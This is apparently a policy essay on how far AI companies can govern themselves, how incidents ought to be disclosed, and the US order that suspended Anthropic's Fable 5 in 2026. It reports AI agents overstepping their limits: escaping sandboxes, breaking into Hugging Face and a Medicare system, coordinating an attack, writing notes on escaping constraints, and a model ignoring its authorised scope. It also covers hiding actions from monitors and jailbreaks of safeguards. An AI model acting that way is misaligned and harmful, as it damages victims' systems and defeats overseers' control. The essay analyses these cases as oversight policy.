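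The self-graded goals also have some value. In February Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the work on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters. This goal is much more specific than most of the 2023 commitments. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal didn't require it to delay a product.

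Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in October 2026 in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed Anthropic's retreats and Amodei replied with its sacrifices. Besides the lost pledge, Calvin cited a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. If he is right, the difference matters because California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, which gives a company a reason to put as little as possible in it. Amodei's list included support for California's safety law, aggressive filters against biological misuse, and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, but suspects that other considerations partly forced several of them.

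### What the companies gave up in 2026

The delay to Mythos was one of several occasions in 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic held something back.

| What the company did | How long it lasted | Before or after outside exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back general release of Mythos | February to June | Before |
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | After the attack on Hugging Face became public |
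| Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Several weeks | Announced after it disclosed break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Before, but under close scrutiny |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release | No new date announced at the time | Before, but under close scrutiny |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Before |

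OpenAI's August pause is weak evidence that companies keep costly safety promises, because it followed a public disaster. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources into safety, but almost any company would have done something similar after such a disaster. The steps Anthropic announced at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* are weak evidence for broadly the same reason.

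The September pause is more interesting because OpenAI caught the problem itself and stopped before the public knew about it. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then built offline training environments and had its strongest models try to escape from them.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI paused training for 11 days, fixed the flaws the agents had found and restarted on 1 October. The pause did some good, but OpenAI alone decided when the work was finished. Earlier in the year, a separate review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to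 hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither group had verified the fixes.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-governance, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve it, since an agent that ignores its limits is a bad product and a legal risk, but companies under competitive pressure often release bad products anyway.

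Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company acting without an incident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it, and OpenAI's 11-day pause about an eighth. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. These estimates come from people with a reason to make the sacrifice look large, and neither company seems to have published a figure for lost revenue.

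techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. But the author, who is scathing about the essay, still believes that the company moved something. Anthropic's October prospectus for selling shares to the public had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and lying in a prospectus carries legal risk. So part of the reason to believe Anthropic's voluntary restraint is that securities law punishes false statements about it. METR's staff, who have worked inside Anthropic since October, could also check the January date, which outsiders couldn't have done a year earlier.

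Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, by 8% according to a Financial Times figure cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). This doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing. Investors had known about a delay from the prospectus for a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index company MSCI was adding them.

A better objection is that much of the work also served Anthropic's own interests. The delay was partly to protect model weights, some of the company's most valuable property, and any large company would want to fix the 18,000 internal security issues that Anthropic says it found. The staffing changes are harder to explain this way. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from teams that train and run its models,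 and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards caught up. Older plans went ahead, though, and Anthropic had released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the essay.

Even a costly delay may be much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right, self-governance can't make the risk very small, however sincere the companies are, because no company is many years ahead of its competitors.

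The 2026 pauses show that companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety without being forced to, which is different from keeping a promise. No published rule appears to have required Anthropic to wait until January, so it wouldn't have broken its word by starting in November. Its choice is good evidence about the people now running the company, but weaker evidence about their successors, or about what the same people would do if a rival were two months ahead.

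### Nuclear plants, brokers and aircraft

Some older industries have let companies check themselves for decades, with very different results.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that an accident at any plant could end the whole industry. INPO sent teams that included engineers borrowed from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. It kept the grades from the public but discussed them at a private meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

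Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly blamed the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on a regulator in the background that could close a plant. American reactors did become more reliable in the 1980s, but the Commission had also tightened its rules, so INPO can't take all the credit.

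American stockbrokers have a self-regulator with more formal powers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules, inspects firms and can ban people from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of its rules, hears appeals and can change the rules itself. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

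In the 1990s the SEC had to discipline FINRA's predecessor, a self-regulator for securities dealers. In 1994 two economists noticed from trading data that dealers on the Nasdaq market were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. The self-regulator had failed to stop this. In 1996 the SEC censured it, and it agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision. The government could discipline the self-regulator as well as the firms, and outsiders had enough data to notice the problem.

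Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator has the power to block a product but doesn't know enough about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of aircraft on its behalf. While developing the MAX, Boeing gave more power to software that could push the plane's nose down, and the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know about the change. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A U.S. House committee later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this approval work said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA could legally have refused to approve the plane at any time. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

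The table compares the conditions in these industries with those for frontier AI in the United States.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Brokers | Boeing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the firms take part | Yes | Yes, by law | Only one firm involved | No: Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord |
| The checkers don't work for the firm they check | Yes | Yes, though the industry pays for them | No | Partly: METR has this role at Anthropic |
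| One firm's accident badly hurts the others | Yes | Sometimes | Not much | Probably, if it is large enough |
| A regulator can stop the activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through laws written for other purposes |
| The regulator knows enough to use its power | Usually | Not always | No | No |

The fourth row matters most, because all three industries had a regulator that could step in and the US has no equivalent for frontier AI. Export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June, but Congress didn't write export law to deal with unsafe training runs. The EU is closer to meeting this condition, since the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the European market. Boeing's case suggests that the last row matters almost as much, because a regulator that relies on the company's employees for its facts may not learn that it should step in until people have died.

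AI companies also face more competition than nuclear operators did. Most American power companies in the 1980s were local monopolies and could often recover the cost of safety work through their rates, so they lost little by helping one another. An AI developer that spends six weeks on security can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Even if AI companies copied INPO exactly and Congress created a regulator to back it, they would still have a stronger reason to cut corners than the power companies did.

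### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a company publicly promising to hold back any model that crossed an exact threshold, then doing so with a finished model while a rival launched something similar. An outside evaluator would need to confirm the test result. If two or three companies did this, critics would have to concede that self-governance can work even when it costs companies money. If companies loosened their thresholds in the weeks around a bad result, the critics' case would be much stronger than it is now. Dated versions of the policies would show this if the companies also said when they ran the tests.

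Anthropic may provide an early test in January 2027, since it has said it could extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. It would help if Anthropic published the standard it is trying to meet and if METR reported, before training began, whether Anthropic had met it. Extending the delay after a competitor had released a better model would be far more impressive than the first six weeks of delay. The equivalent at OpenAI would be for outsiders to rerun the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and to do so before the company releases that model or a successor.

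Europe offers a way to test whether companies keep their safety promises because of regulators. The European Commission can act on models sold there, but probably not on those an American developer uses only internally. Evaluators with access to both could compare how carefully the company tests and guards them. If it takes equal care with a comparably dangerous internal model, it has some motive other than fear of the regulator, which would support the case for self-governance. If it is much more careless with the internal model, the regulator is probably the main reason it is careful with the models it sells.

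## Who should be told what, and how soon?

Outsiders can judge whether a company keeps its safety promises only if they hear about its mistakes. If the company publishes them, anyone can check and dispute its account. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, many news outlets said the models had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought this was misleading. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that she blamed faulty reward functions in a task OpenAI directed the models to do. She may be wrong, but she could hardly have joined the argument if OpenAI had told only a regulator.

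Some facts, though, help attackers, thieves or competitors once disclosed, and the length of delay they justify varies. Disclosing a flaw is dangerous until most users have installed the patch, while a training method may stay valuable for a year or more. The date of an attack helps none of these groups, yet Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed exactly when theirs took place.

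Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, has a sensible disclosure policy. It normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since July 2025 it has also publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker. This warns users early but delays the release of details that would help attackers.

### The Hugging Face breach

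The table combines several accounts of the breach. Much of its information about what OpenAI knew comes from Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any when Reuters asked.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI's research environment communicated with one another in unexpected ways | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI |
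| Early July | Agents caused an outage in an internal system | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI |
| 9 July | Agents tried to get out of their test environment | Apparently nobody, including OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by about the end of the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff found clues in their logs | OpenAI |
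| About 20 July | The two companies first discussed the attack | Hugging Face, which had already called the FBI |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, and OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials at other services | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups published technical reports | The public |

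Hugging Face published first even though it knew less. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out three days after the attack ended and said the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. An early report can be useful if it says plainly what the investigators don't know yet.

That report may also have led OpenAI to find out what its agents had done. Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face had gone public, although Reuters couldn't establish what made OpenAI's staff search the logs. If the disclosure was the reason, that is a good argument for publishing, because a confidential report to the FBI might not have reached the people who could recognise the agents as their own.

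Other victims emerged later. The cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the escaped model had used an unprotected service belonging to one of its customers, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Modal said its own platform wasn't compromised.

The earliest warnings stayed inside OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour that led to the breach back more than two months. Three of Reuters' sources also described earlier signs of trouble, including notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's constraints, but Reuters couldn't link these to the attack. A rule requiring reports only after someone was harmed would not have covered any of this. A duty to report near misses might have given a regulator weeks of warning, though officials receiving hundreds of such reports could easily have overlooked the important one.

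OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, who published 91 pages. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the agents' behaviour in May and the week when OpenAI worked out it was responsible. The public therefore depends on OpenAI and anonymous sources to learn much of who knew what, and when. A reviewer should be able to follow the evidence outside the dates the company chooses.

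### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the agents' escape, an OpenAI agent accessed a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

A reporting deadline shortens only the part of the delay between noticing the access and telling the government. If OpenAI noticed the access on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and 40 more to tell the government. If it noticed on 31 August, it took 74 days to notice and 10 more to tell the government. So at least half of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

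Deadlines in safety laws usually run from discovery. A 72-hour deadline would have brought OpenAI's notice forward by 7 to 37 days. A 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by at most 25 days, and possibly not at all. OpenAI may have had a decent reason to wait, such as confirming what the agent had reached, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check its records or close the gap that let the intruder in.

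Finding incidents sooner would help more than a shorter reporting deadline. Four of Reuters' sources said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A law could require a company to review its agents' logs within a week, probably with AI doing most of the reading, and to slow its tests if it couldn't keep up. Every incident report should also give the dates on which the event happened, the company found it and the company told the victim. Otherwise a company that rarely checks its logs could appear to report promptly.

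### Models at work inside the company

Many duties begin when a company releases a model, but the company may use it for months before then. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to write code and run experiments from February, and releases it in September. If the law requires a safety report at release, outsiders get it after the company has used the model for seven months. The White House's 30-day review comes too late to help much.

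A company that delays a model's release out of caution also delays any duty that depends on general release. Anthropic's delay of Mythos had this effect, although it protected the public from misuse. Other models are never released. OpenAI says a highly capable research model that it used only internally was responsible for much of the attack on Hugging Face. It never intended to release that model, so a duty tied to release would never have applied.

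State laws already require some information about internal use, and ARI wants quarterly filings on automated research. Other reporting duties could reasonably start when a model first gets access to a company's tools and systems. Companies will object that they train many experimental models and can't file a report on each. They could file only when a model scores higher on tests of dangerous capabilities than any model they have already reported, or when they give it much wider permissions.

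A report on a single model can miss a danger that comes from many agents working together. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants reviewers to look at which models call on which others and what tools and data they can reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, coordinated the attack among themselves. An overseer needs to know what the company connected to its models as well as how each model scored on its own.

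### Public, confidential, classified or layered?

A government could send all this information to different audiences. The table gives four possibilities.

| Scheme | Who can check the company's account | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full public reporting | Anyone | Attackers and rivals read it too, and companies may write less down |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | The regulator and any experts it consults | The public can't tell whether the regulator did anything |
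| Classified reports | Officials and others with security clearances | Victims and independent researchers may hear nothing |
| Layers | Anyone can check the basic facts, and officials can check the rest | Somebody has to decide what goes in each layer |

Confidentiality has worked well in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to describe near misses that nobody else would have noticed. AI companies might be equally candid under such a system, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a report was about.

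Classified reporting suits a narrower set of facts. If a model finds a way to break a widely used encryption method, hardly anyone should see how until there is a replacement. Classifying the fact that officials reviewed a model is much harder to justify. De Mooy argues that secrecy should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She wants the government to publish yearly statistics on the models it has examined and to notify the public promptly when it restricts one. American export rules already work roughly like this. For decades, the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified.

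Layered disclosure seems the best of the four options. The victim should hear first, with enough detail to protect itself. A regulator should get the full account within days. The public should get the date, the company's name and the harm soon afterwards, and the technical details once they are no longer dangerous. But companies and officials will both be tempted to put embarrassing facts in the secret layer. De Mooy suggests telling an inspector general or Congress when the reviewing agency fails to report. Giving every secret item an expiry date would also help, because an official would then have to justify keeping it secret for longer.

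### The "AI 2040" plan

AI 2040 describes a far more ambitious plan. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to develop AI safely and verify each other's compliance. Under its preferred option, Total Research Transparency, almost all the code, experiments and algorithms of frontier projects would become public immediately. Model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay inside guarded data centres.

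To make the weights harder to steal, the plan limits the information leaving these data centres to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief could still extract a hypothetical two-terabyte model in about 23 days. The limit therefore depends on another part of the plan, which puts a copy of all outgoing data in a public database, so a thief would have to hide the weights among data that anyone could inspect.

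The plan compares this option with three others:

| Option | What leaves the research data centres | Share of new algorithms likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | Nearly all research, at once | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that American and Chinese auditors approve, and researchers, who can come and go | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Model weights, but no researchers or auditors | About 14% |
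| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | None |

The percentages are very rough guesses. The first figure is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay secret.

The choice between the first three options depends mainly on whether bad regulation or secret AI projects are the greater danger. If research stays secret, the officials who write the rules have to rely on experts at the companies they regulate. If research is public, independent researchers can find mistakes in a company's safety argument, and companies have less reason to race for better algorithms that rivals could copy at once. But a secret project could copy those algorithms too. AI 2040 considers bad regulation the greater danger, but admits that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

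This judgement would be reasonable if the United States and China already had a deal limiting how fast either can go, but they don't. An American company that published everything today would help competitors who have promised nothing in return. The plan would also have to include cyberattack logs among the few things it keeps secret, since they may contain working instructions. Filtered transparency is closer to what METR does at Anthropic, where outsiders see a great deal and publish a report with limited redactions. Governments could require that much from American companies without waiting for China.

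### The Super Intelligence Force's reporting system

The US government is planning a more modest system. Stan reports that Emil Michael is building it for the Super Intelligence Force, and that it is supposed to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case showed why it might want that warning. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, but the case became public only in October. The department processed none of the applications, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

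The Force told Axios that reporting and fixing incidents is a national-security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News notes that the report gave no penalties and no way to monitor compliance. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Jay Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, so the duty probably isn't mandatory yet. De Mooy points out that an executive order can't create new penalties unless it uses powers Congress has already granted.

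Self-reporting would leave officials dependent on what companies notice and admit. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, wants the government to be able to verify companies' claims and suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials checked compliance.

The Force hasn't settled the harder question of what happens to a report after it arrives. Clayton has said that companies are responsible when their products hack websites, which is fair to the victims, but a company that expects its report to go straight to a prosecutor will ask its lawyers to write it. The Force could copy NASA's scheme by treating prompt reports of near misses leniently and punishing companies that hide them. It should also guarantee that victims hear within a fixed time, because a report that reached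 only the government would have done little to help Hugging Face.

### Did officials tell CAISI to stop publishing?

Trump administration officials almost certainly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, although nobody has published a written order. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to halt publication while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. A White House spokeswoman responded with a general statement about agencies working together, according to the article, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

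Other events support the report. In May the Commerce Department removed its announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI's safety reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

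The centre has made some of its work public. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much a model improves what a person could do without it. A draft on testing methods is welcome, but it doesn't replace assessments of particular models.

Officials could defend a short pause while they decided which results were too dangerous to publish. But the new testing framework was finished by August, and the assessments hadn't returned three months later. Some people told the Associated Press that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Even so, the public can't know whether officials have softened the findings if none are published.

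The public can also request information under freedom of information law. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. A court can review such a refusal, but a lawsuit that takes months is too slow to help somebody deciding whether to install a model next week.

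### Employees who report dangers

If a company and the government both keep quiet, the public may depend on employees for information. Employees can also report things that no formal scheme asks for, such as a manager telling staff to stop looking for problems. Their public warnings may affect policy. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI, though the timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the changes.

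Employees of AI companies have sometimes risked losing money by speaking out. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. That June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

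California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who report safety risks. An employee whose job involves managing the most serious risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal officials or certain colleagues, even if the company has broken no law. The company can't punish the employee or use a contract to stop the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

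The protection has two large gaps. It covers only safety staff, so an engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on weaker general laws. It also doesn't cover talking to journalists. If any of Reuters' sources on the Hugging Face breach worked at OpenAI, SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected them, although the public learned a good deal from them that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. A bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide, including contractors.

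Security-led control would make such warnings riskier. An employee who gives classified information to a reporter can go to prison, however serious the danger. Employees with clearances can lawfully go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but those bodies can't always tell the public what they learn. If the government classifies more of what AI companies do, it should write down which complaints employees can still make openly.

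### One incident under three models

Suppose a model in training exceeds its permissions on 1 March and opens files on a supplier's computer. An engineer discovers this on 11 March. Under self-governance, the company follows its own policy and has an embedded evaluator. Under public representation, a law requires the company to tell the supplier and a civilian regulator within 72 hours, and the public within 30 days. Under security-led control, the company sends a classified report within 24 hours and the agencies decide who else is told. These rules are invented, but each resembles an existing or proposed one.

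| Who learns of it | Self-governance | Public representation | Security-led control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's managers | 11 March | 11 March | 11 March |
| The embedded evaluator | Probably within days | Probably within days, if the company has one | Only with a security clearance |
| The supplier | When the company decides | By 14 March | When the agencies agree |
| The civilian regulator | Only if the company volunteers it | By 14 March | Only if the agencies share it |
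| The security agencies | Only if the company asks for help | When the regulator passes it on | By 12 March |
| Legislators | When the public does | Soon after 14 March, in confidence | A few members, in a closed briefing |
| Rival developers | If the company warns them | When the regulator issues an alert | If their staff have clearances |
| The public | When the company publishes, or never | By 10 April | Perhaps never |

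The security agencies learn fastest when they run oversight themselves, which would matter if the model had found a flaw that a foreign state could use. That system could leave the supplier uninformed, because officials might not want to reveal what they know. Public representation is slower for the agencies but gives the supplier a date it can rely on. Its drawback is that a report written within 72 hours may be wrong, so the regulator will need to accept corrections without treating each one as evidence of a lie.

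Under self-governance, the supplier could find out soonest, because the company is free to call on 11 March. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about two days of finding clues in its logs, but that attack was already in the news and the FBI knew about it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government what it had found.

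## Who should be able to stop a model, and on what evidence?

In June 2026, the US government took about a day to decide to stop Anthropic's newest model after hearing that it might be dangerous, and users worldwide lost access to it. The case is a good test of the power to stop a model because the model later became available again and both sides have explained their actions at length.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

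Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and that officials hadn't objected.

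On a call with White House officials about another matter on 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned that his researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

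The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic take both models down within 90 minutes. It didn't, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it cut everyone off. The programmer Simon Willison, who was testing his access about once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm (*Statement on the US government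 directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse than before.

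### What the two sides say

The government's main complaint is that Anthropic didn't take the warning seriously. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and officials then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026).

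Officials also believed the jailbreak gave ordinary users of Fable 5 the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. One official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. If both claims were right, waiting a week for a formal hearing could have been a bad mistake.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody in the White House had raised this with it, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more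 organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China.

Anthropic was losing sales and preparing to sell shares to the public when it gave its version of events. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and the letter didn't specify the danger. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, Anthropic said its tests had confirmed that several weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. This account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

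Many security researchers sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response didn't match its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reviewer. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, describes an open letter from nearly 80 security executives and experts, who argued that other models were also good at finding flaws and that the order took a useful tool away from the people who fix them.

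The two sides' technical claims might both be true. A senior White House official reportedly said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, although the source, We Got This Covered, is an entertainment site. The NSA could have confirmed that the jailbreak worked without checking whether weaker models could do the same things with no jailbreak. Officials could have checked this by giving several public models the same task, probably in less than a day. On the public evidence, the order looks like a mistake, or at least it should have ended within days, though classified evidence could change that judgement.

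The administration and Anthropic don't even agree about the phone calls. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday. A source at the company said the government called at 1 pm with the 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. A short, timestamped written request would have settled this.

### Was the order legal?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a model that can help both attackers and defenders is exactly what they are meant to cover.

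The rules Lutnick cited were a poor fit, though. According to a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review, one of them concerns military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order covered foreigners from everywhere, and an exemption for widely distributed software might have applied. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because these powers weren't designed for publicly available AI systems that people use over the internet.

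The controls ended before a court could rule on any of this. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because American export law exempts these decisions from the statute that normally lets courts review agency actions. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the order violated the Constitution or that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

Congress has not yet changed the law. In July, about six weeks after the order, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency power to suspend models. Their June draft had no such power. They may have added it in response to the Fable 5 case, though the timing doesn't prove it. According to De Mooy, a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of any serious incident reported to it. She also cites a Congressional Research Service report that raises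 the question of whether a statute should require reviews of frontier models.

### What a stop order should include

De Mooy wrote her five questions for the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, but they also work well for an order like this one.

| Question | The Fable 5 order | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| Which models can the government act against? | No published threshold | Public categories of dangerous capability, even if the tests stay secret |
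| How long can a restriction last? | "Until further notice" | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who keeps access in the meantime? | Partners approved by the government, with no published criteria | Published criteria |
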